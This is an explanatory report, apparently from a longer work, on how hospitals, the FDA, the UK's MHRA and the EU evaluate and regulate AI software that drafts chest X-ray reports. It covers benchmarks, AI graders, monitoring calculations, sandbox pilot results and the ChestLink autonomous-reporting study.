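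The practice should also keep an inventory of its AI tools, recording each tool's version, deployment date, intended use, local test results and monitoring data. When a maker updates its model, the hospital can then tell which version produced a faulty draft and whether the local tests covered that version. Radiologists should receive new training after each update.

Monitoring is meant to catch drift, a gradual decline in performance as patients, equipment or practice change. It provides the evidence needed for claim 6, that safety persists after such changes. The College advises practices to log when radiologists accept or reject AI output, check results for different groups of patients, and decide who can switch a tool off. In its comments, it also says hospitals should track delayed and failed data transfers, which would help expose the kind of error Northwestern found. New imaging protocols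 or a newly acquired hospital should prompt another test. If performance falls, the hospital can return to an earlier version or suspend the tool.

The College also runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares AI results with labels taken from radiologists' final reports and lets a hospital see how others using AI for the same task are doing. Pooling cases across hospitals helps with rare findings. But comparing AI results with final reports is less informative for drafts, because the final report may be an edited copy of the draft. If radiologists become less careful, they change fewer words and agreement rises, so a dashboard could show improvement while more errors reach patients. To detect this, a hospital could regularly have a second radiologist read a random sample of X-rays without seeing the draft, and compare that reading with the signed report.

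## The FDA and software that drafts reports from images

A company normally needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a drafting tool to American hospitals. The FDA has authorised many programs that look for particular findings in medical images, but none that writes a report from them. In August 2026 it asked the public how it should judge medical devices that use generative AI, which would include drafting tools.

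### Clearance and designation

According to its August paper, the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The agency judges each device against its intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the device does, for whom and under whose supervision. A company might sell the same model to move suspected pneumothoraxes up a radiologist's worklist, to write drafts that a radiologist checks, or to report normal X-rays with no radiologist involved. The FDA would want different evidence for each use.

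Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, a route for moderate-risk devices. The maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* lists the points of comparison as intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. Because clearance rests on this comparison, the maker doesn't usually have to show that patients do better with its product.

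The first product of a new kind has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can use a slower route called De Novo, and makers of later products can then cite the first one as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

Breakthrough designation comes before authorisation and means much less. The FDA gives it to devices that could improve the treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The company gets more contact with FDA staff during development and priority review when it applies for authorisation. The designation doesn't allow the company to sell the device, because the FDA has only judged that the device might offer a benefit.

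### Why a detector is easier to test

In September 2026 the FDA cleared a detector from DeepHealth that uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Because a detector's possible outputs are known in advance, the clearance shows that the agency will accept such a model inside a device, but not that it will accept free text. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA's paper defines generative AI by its production of new content such as text or images.

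A pneumothorax detector can make two kinds of mistake, misses and false alarms. Its maker can collect 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 300 without, and set the pass mark before the test. If the detector finds 285 of the 300 cases, its sensitivity is 95% (95% confidence interval about 92% to 97%), which is easy to compare with the sensitivity of a predicate device.

Suppose that a drafting tool reports only ten findings. Each can be absent, or it can be small, moderate or large on the left, the right or both sides. That gives ten possibilities per finding and ten billion different reports, before any variation in wording. A maker can test the findings one at a time instead of testing every combination, but it would need enough cases of each. The test would still not cover false comparisons with prior studies, sentences that contradict each other, or claims about a finding outside the ten.

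As a compromise, software can insert the results of several detectors into ready-made sentences, much as the reporting software at Changi General Hospital did with the tags that radiologists had accepted. Each sentence then corresponds to a finding that the maker can test separately. Such a report is less flexible than one from a large multimodal model, but the maker can list everything it might contain.

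### Three designations and no authorised product

Aidoc and a subsidiary of the radiology group Radiology Partners have Breakthrough designations from the FDA for tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, according to MedTech Dive. Harrison.ai also has one for a tool that drafts reports, but none of these designations is a clearance.

A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive after the August paper that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. The Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 AI devices and also found none that were generative.

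In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product that complicates this answer, UpDoc's software for following up patients between visits. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision, with a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. Perhaps the department doesn't count it as generative because the protocol determines the medical decisions. In any case, UpDoc's software doesn't interpret X-rays, so its clearance is little help to the maker of a drafting tool.

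Some software that writes part of a report may not need device review. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* describes a tool that proposes a summary of a radiologist's written findings for the radiologist to revise. The updated guidance could affect how the FDA treats such a tool, but software that analyses the images directly remains a regulated device. A program that drafts the Impression from dictated findings may produce the same two lines of text as one that drafts the whole report from the X-ray, but with the first program, a radiologist has already interpreted the image.

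This distinction gives companies a reason to keep their products outside FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that many companies are waiting for the FDA to clarify what evidence it needs.

### Hospitals that build their own model

Northwestern Medicine used a model built by its own engineers. The law is less clear for such models than for commercial products. Federal law exempts licensed practitioners from registering as device makers if they make devices solely for use in their own practice, and the requirement to file a 510(k) applies to makers who must register. A radiologist who writes a small program for personal use easily qualifies for this exemption. It is much harder to apply the exemption to a model that serves many radiologists across 12 hospitals,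 and a hospital that sold its model to others would not qualify.

The exemption depends on who made the device and who uses it, so qualifying for it is not evidence that the device is safe. A hospital that relies on the exemption has to do the testing that the FDA would otherwise have required of a company. This is one reason the American College of Radiology advises additional oversight for locally built models.

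### A petition to skip review

The FDA has not yet authorised a tool that drafts reports. Meanwhile, a petition asked the agency to stop reviewing some simpler radiology AI before sale. The petition covered computer-aided detection and diagnosis devices, which mark or characterise a finding, and computer-aided triage devices, which alert staff to an urgent case. The American College of Radiology responded in *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition*, dated 24 February 2026. The FDA denied the petition in April.

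The law allows such an exemption if the FDA does not need a 510(k) to have reasonable assurance that devices of that type are safe and effective. An exempt device still has to meet the other rules for its type, but the maker can sell it without first showing the FDA its test results. Hospitals would then have had to check for themselves whether a pneumothorax detector worked as its maker claimed.

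The petition didn't cover drafting tools, but the decision still matters for them. The claims made for detectors are among the easiest in medical AI to check, and the FDA still checks them before sale, so an exemption for software that writes about any finding would be much harder to justify.

### What the FDA proposed in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it sets no requirements for companies. According to its web page, it doesn't describe the evidence the agency expects in future applications or address whether the agency already has the legal authority for the approaches discussed. It does give the fullest picture so far of how the FDA might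 test a drafting tool.

The paper starts with a grid for judging risk. The horizontal axis records what the software does and how independently:

- It gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
- It directs an action, for example by telling someone to seek emergency care.
- It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts on its own.

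The vertical axis shows how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it, from limited to severe. Innolitics gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, though both are only information. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

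The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction wouldn't make it less directive. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the same output may carry a different risk for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist. A measurement that the user can't check may also be risky, even if it doesn't direct anyone to do anything.

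### A chest X-ray drafting tool on the grid

The FDA has not published a placement for a drafting tool, but its criteria are specific enough to try one. If a draft missed the pneumothorax of the man with cirrhosis, his collapsing lung could go untreated, which is a severe consequence. Missing some expected calcium in an old man's aorta would do little or no harm. Because the tool writes about both findings and its maker can't promise that it will make only the harmless mistakes, the tool as a whole belongs near the top of the vertical axis.

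Its horizontal position depends on the text and on who reads it:

| Use of the drafting tool | Activity | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the Findings for a radiologist to check | Mostly non-directive information | Severe |
| Drafts an Impression that advises urgent treatment or a CT scan | Action-directing information | Severe |
| Shows the unsigned draft to an emergency doctor | Action-directing, for a reader less able to check it | Severe |
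| Sends out reports on X-rays it considers normal, with no radiologist | Fully autonomous action | Severe |

The usual product would cover the first two rows of the grid, towards the left. If a hospital let emergency doctors read drafts at night before a radiologist arrived, the product could move far to the right even if the model stayed the same. A clear intended use would rule this out, and the software could enforce the rule by hiding unsigned drafts.

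Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to a standard method for medical devices that combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, less oversight means a higher probability of harm, which is why risk increases towards the right. But a radiologist's check lowers that probability only to the extent that the radiologist catches the software's errors. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists often went wrong after a wrong suggestion, which is a good reason to measure the check's effect before giving the maker credit for it.

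The grid also has no axis for how hard a tool is to test. A detector and a drafting tool could land in nearly the same place on it, because both inform a radiologist and a missed pneumothorax can do the same harm in either case. But the drafting tool is much harder to test because it can write so many different things.

### Ten elements to test

For premarket testing, the FDA borrows from how medicine assesses doctors, who take exams and then work under supervision. The agency reasons that nobody can test a device with open-ended inputs on every input, just as nobody tests a doctor on every patient they might meet. The FDA would first benchmark the device outside patient care and then confirm the results under clinical conditions.

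The benchmarking would apply to the device as users receive it, including its prompts, settings and interface. A foundation model's score on MIMIC-CXR would not be enough by itself, even if the device used that model.

Innolitics lists ten elements that benchmarking could cover, depending on the device's use and risk. The right-hand column below applies each one to draft chest X-ray reports.

| Element | What it could mean for a chest X-ray draft |
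|---|---|
| Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Puts a large pneumothorax first and marks it as urgent, without calling every finding urgent |
| Staying within scope | Declines an X-ray of the abdomen if the product is only for chests |
| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | Expresses doubt when the image is unclear |
| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Reports the right findings and draws a sensible conclusion |
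| Information gathering and analysis | Answers the referring doctor's question and uses the prior study |
| Quantitative and measurement analysis | Gives the size of a nodule correctly |
| Communication and comprehension | Uses clear wording and doesn't encourage automation bias |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Reports the same findings when the same X-ray is run again |
| Performance in subgroups | Works equally well for women and men, and for old and young patients |
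| Agentic competencies | Applies if the software also acts, for example by fetching scans or sending alerts |

Several elements are clearly aimed at chatbots. The details in Innolitics' list include emotional manipulation, accents and drug doses, which hardly matter for a chest X-ray. Image tests are less prominent, and no element specifically covers whether the output depends on the image (claim 2). A text-only model topped a chest X-ray benchmark, so this dependence should be tested explicitly. The swap test, which changes the X-ray and keeps the prompt, would fit under robustness.

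A drafting tool can also fail by being too cautious. The FDA would count needless escalation and needless refusal as failures, along with failing to escalate or refuse when necessary. A maker therefore could not pass the safety elements with a tool that recommends a CT scan for everyone.

### Public benchmarks and AI graders

The FDA names three problems with public benchmarks, and all three affect the open datasets in radiology. Contamination means that a model has seen the test cases in training, which is a particular risk for VQA-RAD. Saturation means that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Poor representativeness means that the test cases differ from the patients the device is for. The cases in MIMIC-CXR, for example, differ from the patients at almost any hospital outside Boston.

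One remedy is to keep test cases secret. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA asks whether qualified third parties could hold such datasets, run some of the tests or supply expert graders. A shared private test set would let reviewers compare products on the same cases instead of each company's own. But the cases would need regular replacement, and a private collection from a few hospitals could be as unrepresentative as a public one. The agency also invites synthetic test data and asks how makers should account for its differences from real data.

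Makers would have to decide how a device will be tested before seeing the results. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the test's scope, evaluation methods, scoring rubrics, expert graders and acceptance criteria among the things to specify in advance. This would stop the maker of a drafting tool from trying several automatic scores and publishing the one on which the tool did best.

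The graders should be independent of both the company and the model's developer, and the FDA says the same would apply to a language model used as a grader. A company whose drafting tool used an OpenAI model would presumably need a grader from another developer. Innolitics takes the FDA's statement as written confirmation that AI graders are admissible. That reads a little too much into a paper that sets no policy, though the paper does show that the FDA is considering them.

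AI graders would make large tests affordable, but their errors can distort the result. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 drafts contain a significant error. An AI grader catches 80% of them, or 240, and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,700 good drafts, or 194. It flags 434 in total, so the error rate appears to be 4.3% when it is really 3%. If the grader's own error rates are known, a standard formula recovers the true figure:

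true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

Here that is (0.0434 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 3%.

Clinicians have to grade a sample of reports to measure the AI grader's sensitivity and false-flag rate. Innolitics suggests having people annotate 1,000 reports before an AI grader takes over. At an error rate of 3%, about 30 of those reports would contain a significant error. If the grader caught 24 of the 30, its true sensitivity could be from about 63% to 90%, and the corrected error rate from 2.7% to 3.8%, even if the false-flag rate were known exactly. A better sample would include many more drafts with errors, especially omissions, which language-model judges tend to miscount.

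### Five ways to confirm the results

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not predict how a device performs in clinical use. It lists five ways to find out, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients, and says that a prospective study may not always be necessary:

1. *Retrospective evaluation* runs the device on past patients' data. For a drafting tool, X-rays from several hospitals could support claim 3.
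2. *Shadow deployment* can reveal problems such as late data, which affected Northwestern's pneumothorax flags.
3. *Standardised patient interactions* use trained actors. They suit a chatbot that talks to patients, but are of no use for reading X-rays.
4. *Clinician adjudication* has clinicians judge the device's output on real cases, like the grading studies of drafts.
5. *A prospective study* follows the device's use in new patients and may be randomised.

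The first four methods could all leave out the radiologist who edits the draft. In a shadow deployment, nobody giving care sees the output, so it can't show whether drafts make radiologists less alert. A drafting tool with excellent results from the first two methods would still have no direct evidence for claim 4. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA partly recognises this problem, since it says the right thing to evaluate may be the clinician and the AI together. A drafting tool clearly should be evaluated this way. A reader study could provide this evidence on past cases before a prospective study exposes any patients to the tool.

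The choice of comparison also affects the result. For outputs with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. A panel's consensus is the more demanding standard and costs more, because several radiologists have to read each X-ray. The median is more realistic, but half of radiologists perform better than that, and their patients could be worse off if they relied too heavily on a tool that only matched it.

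The agency also asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would get without it, such as a delayed specialist review. If an X-ray would otherwise wait two days for a radiologist, a draft with more errors might still help if someone acted on it sooner. In a hospital where a radiologist reads every X-ray within the hour, the same error rate could make the device unacceptable. A maker could choose the comparison that favours its device, so the FDA would need to tie the comparison to the device's intended use.

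The paper doesn't specify how large these studies should be or what counts as passing. Lenz objects that it doesn't discuss how makers should derive acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs vary, which should arguably be settled before any tests are chosen. Even with better benchmarks, someone must decide how many missed pneumothoraxes per thousand are tolerable in draft reports, and whether fewer missed fractures can make up for them.

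### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

In the paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. It describes three kinds of monitoring: the maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes to the model, independent clinicians could review samples of real outputs, and software could detect drift. The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do part of this work, and how to evaluate those agents.

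Innolitics argues strongly for relying less on premarket studies and more on monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one set of patients months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company with no sales yet, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about unpredicted failures is sound. Northwestern's shadow deployment also showed that testing software on rare emergencies requires more cases than most premarket studies could collect.

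How well monitoring protects patients depends on how quickly it detects a problem. Suppose that an update raises the share of reports with a critical error from p₀ = 1% to p₁ = 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, clinicians would need to review about this many reports:

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The reviewers would need to check roughly 800 reports, which takes 40 weeks at 20 reports a week. By then, a hospital that signs 1,000 software-drafted reports a week would have about 400 extra reports with critical errors. At 100 reports a week, the review would take eight weeks, and the hospital would have about 80 extra reports with critical errors. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the reviewers notice every critical error.

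A sensible trade between premarket testing and monitoring after launch would keep premarket tests for any problem that past cases can reveal. Testing a drafting tool on several hundred old X-rays with a pneumothorax exposes nobody to harm, so a maker has no good reason to wait until after launch. Monitoring would cover problems that appear only in live use, such as delays in data or radiologists who gradually stop checking the drafts.

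The FDA may not go through with the trade. Lenz points out that earlier guidance already allowed postmarket data to fill some gaps in premarket evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option. It has gone further in TEMPO, a digital health pilot in which companies collect real-world data without the usual premarket authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. The participants include a maker of an AI voice agent for cognitive behavioural therapy.

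Updates raise another difficulty. A maker can use a predetermined change control plan to ask the FDA to agree in advance to certain changes and the tests that must accompany them. This works when the maker controls the changes, but if its product runs on another company's foundation model, that company may change the model before the maker has tested the new version. The FDA asks how makers could detect and respond to these updates, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. For example, a drafting tool could stay on a fixed version of the model until the maker has repeated its tests on the new one.

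The FDA also suggests that model developers could file confidential information about training data, known failures and updates. Device makers could then cite that information in their own applications. Filing would be voluntary, and the agency concedes that developers have limited incentive to disclose. Even a complete file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, so the maker of a drafting tool would still have to test its own product.

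### Responses by the October deadline

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comments continued an older dispute. Al-Faruque's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (2025) reported that AdvaMed, a lobby group for device makers, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways for generative products. In its letter of 19 October 2026, the College urged the FDA to use risk controls that fit the context and to rely on clinical monitoring, according to a headline from Targeted News Service.

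Business groups worry more that the grid will become a new set of legal categories. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, but not to decide its legal class or route to market. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, fears that a small difference in a device's description could lead to very different requirements. Companies would then design products to fall just inside a favourable category.

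Drafting tools show that this fear is reasonable. If a tool that only describes findings needed much less evidence than one that also recommends a CT scan, a company could lower the requirement by deleting the recommendation, without changing the risk of a missed tumour. The Chamber asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also wants the consequences axis to account for any review by a qualified person before someone acts on an output. That would favour drafting tools, which would be fair if makers had to show how many errors the reviewer catches.

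The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks could imply that a device has general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks under the intended conditions. This suits radiology, where a tool can do well on average and still fail on one dangerous finding. However, a list of tasks covers only what its writers thought of, and a tool that may write about anything can also make errors outside that list. A test of drafts probably needs both a fixed list of dangerous findings and an open search for other errors.

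Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health-care provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is true of the model itself, since a hospital can't inspect its training data. But a maker may not know that one hospital's surgical records arrive late, so some testing has to happen at the hospital.

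Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, similarly told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products continue to work well, which in her experience doesn't always happen, and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. She welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring because she considers current standards too loose.

Some developers can proceed without new guidance. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, called guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical. His company already has a designation that lets it talk directly to the FDA's reviewers, and smaller competitors may not have that access.

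Formal guidance could take years. Covington notes that the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices, in 2019, led to an action plan in 2021 and to important guidance some years after that. In the meantime, policy developed through decisions on individual products, and the first change control plans appeared as early as 2020. Policy on drafting software could develop the same way. If the FDA authorises one of the designated tools through the De Novo route, the evidence it accepts will become the starting point for every later product submitted with that tool as its predicate.

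## The United Kingdom and the European Union: rules for generated report text

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has looked at one kind of generated report text through its AI Airlock. This is a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies and the regulator test products together to find out where the rules are unclear. Four companies completed the pilot, which ended in March 2025. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), one of them was Philips, with an early version of a tool called AutoImpression.

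AutoImpression generates the Impression section from the Findings section and does not receive the X-ray. If the radiologist had overlooked a pneumothorax, the tool could not have found it. The pilot is therefore useful evidence about how to judge generated text, but not about whether a model can interpret an image.

### Testing with 4,000 synthetic reports

Philips wanted more reports with abnormal findings to test the tool on, so it started from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-CXR. A language model replaced the findings in each real report but kept its structure, which produced 4,000 synthetic reports. A language model then wrote Impressions for real and synthetic reports.

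Another language model scored each Impression from 0 to 10 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and groundedness. Groundedness means that the Findings support every statement in the Impression. An invented finding should therefore lower the groundedness score, and a missing finding should lower the completeness score.

Two radiologists checked the judge's scores for 70 Impressions. They agreed with 84% of its scores for clarity, 78% for groundedness, 75% for accuracy and 65% for completeness. The judge was weakest at assessing whether an Impression left anything out, and Bologna and colleagues found much the same with judges of whole reports.

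Some of the disagreement came from the definitions. The judge tended to lower the groundedness score when something was missing, so a low score didn't show whether the tool had invented a finding or omitted one. It also gave higher scores to Impressions with recommendations, even when the radiologists thought the recommendations, such as advice to operate, were inappropriate. If a developer used this judge to improve a tool, the tool would probably learn to make more recommendations.

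Philips also planted errors in 20 real and 20 synthetic reports, making five altered versions of each. The errors included swapping left and right, naming the wrong organ and reversing a negative. The published results don't include the share of these errors that the judge caught, which would be the most useful figure for safety. The MHRA concludes that the judge needs refinement to identify clinically significant errors.

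One radiologist could not tell the synthetic reports from real ones, but Philips had deliberately changed the mix of diseases. A test on such reports can show how a tool handles an unusual combination of findings, but not how often the tool would go wrong at a hospital, because a language model chose the cases.

### What the regulator concluded about evidence

The pilot did not assess whether AutoImpression was clinically accurate because time was limited and there was so much data. MHRA says that the potential for harmful errors "remains insufficiently explored". It also says that its findings do not imply any deficiency in the Philips product. The report is not formal guidance.

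The agency names two weaknesses in the evidence. First, the test was based on MIMIC-IV, which had also been used to train the language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, though good practice is to keep training and test data separate. Second, a language model that evaluates another model's text may be prone to the same errors and mark them as correct.

The regulator's staff had no access to the test data, so they could not verify that it met the legal definition of clinical data. They also found no guidance or acceptance criteria for synthetic text. A company therefore cannot cite the pilot as a precedent for using MIMIC-IV, or synthetic reports based on it, to prove that a product is safe.

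In one of the resulting recommendations, the MHRA suggests that guidance could include pass/fail criteria for prompts that lead to significant clinical errors, instead of relying only on quality scores. If 99 Impressions score 9 and one scores 0 because it names the wrong lung, the average is still 8.91, but a pass/fail rule would expose the error.

### Invented and omitted content

The pilot's clearest figures on invented content come from SmartGuideline, a tool from the company AutoMedica that answers doctors' questions using British clinical guidelines. It retrieves the relevant passage before a language model writes the answer. Reviewers found no invented content in 436 answers, compared with 23 cases in 436 answers from GPT-4o without retrieval. By the rule of three, the true rate for SmartGuideline could be as high as about 0.7%.

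An earlier version also produced no invented information, but it failed to answer 35 of 413 questions. AutoMedica reduced this to 5 of 436 in the later version. The pilot's risk assessment gave these failures the lowest severity score because a doctor who gets no answer has nothing to act on. This reasoning does not apply to radiology drafts, which look complete even when a finding is missing.

MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports a similar view among participants, who thought that an omission could do as much harm as invented content, or more, if clinicians don't know that something is missing. Some proposed classing clinical documentation and summaries as a "Caution Zone", where language models need close human supervision. Participants also discussed setting a maximum rate of invented content before approval and monitoring that rate afterwards. A drafting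 tool would also need a limit on omissions, because strict controls on invented content can make it leave out more.

### Does human supervision last?

Another project in the pilot monitored how people used AI on chest X-rays in Glasgow and Leeds. Over time, the Glasgow readers agreed with the AI more often, while agreement in Leeds stayed about the same. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some of their sessions were at night. Leeds had three radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, who worked office hours.

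The MHRA treats the Glasgow trainees' rising agreement with the AI as a sign of automation bias, although the analysis was still in progress. The trainees could also have been learning from correct suggestions. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to check whether agreement also rose in cases where the AI was wrong.

The second phase of the Airlock ran until March 2026. It included TORTUS, a tool that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. Its makers tested two safeguards offline and then in a shadow deployment. One, which removes invented content, worked in both. The other, meant to stop users from manipulating the tool, had a significant effect offline but not in the shadow deployment, because users there weren't trying to manipulate it.

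The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that controlled testing alone does not adequately represent real-world performance. The regulator had seen the same safeguards tested in both controlled and real-world conditions. The report also warns against treating human oversight as a "fixed" safety control, since people may check less carefully once a tool has proved reliable. These findings support the case for separate evidence on claims 4 and 6.

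Britain does not yet have a rule for generated report text. Software with a medical purpose falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which require its benefits to outweigh its known and reasonably foreseeable risks. A score on an open dataset can reveal some of these risks, but it can't establish the benefit to patients. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published recommendations for a new framework on 10 September, and a government response is to follow.

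### How the EU classes diagnostic software

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts products into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Under Rule 11, software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause "a serious deterioration of a person's state of health", and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

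A tool that drafts chest X-ray reports would be at least class IIa. The fact that a missed pneumothorax can be fatal is a good argument for a higher class, though the maker could reply that a radiologist checks every draft. A tool like AutoImpression would probably fall under the same rule, because the rule depends on how doctors use the information, not whether the software analysed an image.

A notified body has to assess any product in class IIa or above before the maker can sell it. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national authorities designate to check products against EU law.

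The maker must also supply a clinical evaluation, a planned review of the evidence that the device is safe and performs as claimed. Article 61 requires "clinical data providing sufficient clinical evidence", and the device has to meet the safety requirements "under the normal conditions of the intended use". European guidance from 2020 divides the evaluation of software into three parts:

- *Valid clinical association* means that the output corresponds to a real medical condition. For pneumothorax on a chest X-ray, textbooks and published studies are enough.
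- *Technical performance* means that the software reliably produces the right output from its input. An open dataset can supply some of this evidence.
- *Clinical performance* means that the output is useful for the intended patients and users. For a drafting tool, the normal conditions of use include a radiologist editing the text, and MIMIC-CXR has no data on that.

After launch, the maker has to keep collecting clinical data and update the conclusions of its evaluation. A dataset whose X-rays end in 2016 can't provide that follow-up.

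### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, a separate EU law from 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. A drafting tool of class IIa or above therefore counts as high-risk. The table lists the four requirements most relevant to draft reports.

| Requirement | Operative words | Would results on one open dataset be enough? |
|---|---|---|
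| Data (Article 10) | "relevant, sufficiently representative" | No, unless the tool is only for patients like those in the dataset |
| Logging (Article 12) | "automatic recording of events" | No, the maker has to build this into the software |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | No, the dataset doesn't include anyone using the tool |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | "an appropriate level of accuracy" | Only in part, as a measurement on one group of patients |

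Article 10 applies to both training and test data, which must suit the tool's intended purpose. Makers must take account of the geographical setting where people will use the system. If a company wanted to sell a drafting tool to hospitals in Spain, X-rays of emergency patients in Boston would be weak evidence that its data were representative. The company could add Spanish images from PadChest, but these also come from a single hospital.

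The data must also be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Two radiologists disputed more than 40% of a sample of MIMIC-CXR labels, so a maker that relied on the labels without checking them would struggle to meet this standard.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires makers to state accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. It largely leaves the choice of metric to the maker, although that choice can change which of two models looks better. Systems must also perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, which a single test before launch can't show.

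Article 14 names automation bias and requires the system to let its users stay aware of it. The planted-error experiments suggest that makers should measure whether readers actually reject wrong suggestions, even if an on-screen warning might be the easiest way to comply. Logs could help with this measurement after launch if they store both the draft and the signed report, as Northwestern's server does.

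### The dates that apply in December 2026

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them by a year, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The main dates for a drafting tool are now:

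- *2 December 2026:* Generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 must mark their output as AI-generated, in a form that software can detect. Newer systems had to do so from the start.
- *2 August 2027:* The European Commission must specify which high-risk requirements can be limited because product law already gives equal or better protection.
- *2 August 2028:* The high-risk requirements start to apply to medical devices.
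- *2 August 2030:* Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, which may include systems for public hospitals.

In December 2026, a company selling a drafting tool in the EU has to comply with the Medical Device Regulation, but not yet with the four requirements in the table. The mark on generated text shows where the text came from, but not whether it is correct.

The postponement also lets a company keep selling an older tool without meeting the high-risk requirements, provided it lawfully sold the first copy before 2 August 2028 and the design doesn't change significantly. The 2030 deadline for public authorities still applies. Replacing the underlying AI model would probably count as a significant change. This gives companies a reason to keep an old model in use when a more accurate one is available, though they would still have to monitor it under the Medical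 Device Regulation.

The requirements could also become weaker before they apply. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's rules do not apply directly, but left medical devices where they were. A Commission proposal of December 2025 would move medical devices there too and relax Rule 11.

### ChestLink: a narrower task

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues some chest X-ray reports with no radiologist involved. It received a European class IIb certificate in 2022. It reports an X-ray only when it rates the chest as normal with high confidence, and it leaves the rest to a radiologist. The main danger is therefore one kind of error, calling an abnormal chest normal, which can be counted.

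Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals (*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, 2023). ChestLink classed 130 as normal, but ten of these were abnormal, including one with a critical abnormality. It caught 99.1% of abnormal X-rays and 99.8% of critical ones, while the radiologists' original reports caught 72.3% and 93.5%.

About 8% of the reports that ChestLink would have issued alone were wrong, but 72% of the patients in this study had an abnormal X-ray. If only 200 of 1,000 patients had an abnormal X-ray and the tool performed equally well, it would report about 226 X-rays as normal, of which about two (0.8%) would be abnormal.

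Because of this caution, ChestLink would have taken over only 28% of the normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all X-rays. The study tested the tool on existing images, so it did not measure what happens to patients when no radiologist reads their reports.

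## Who is liable for an error in an AI-drafted report

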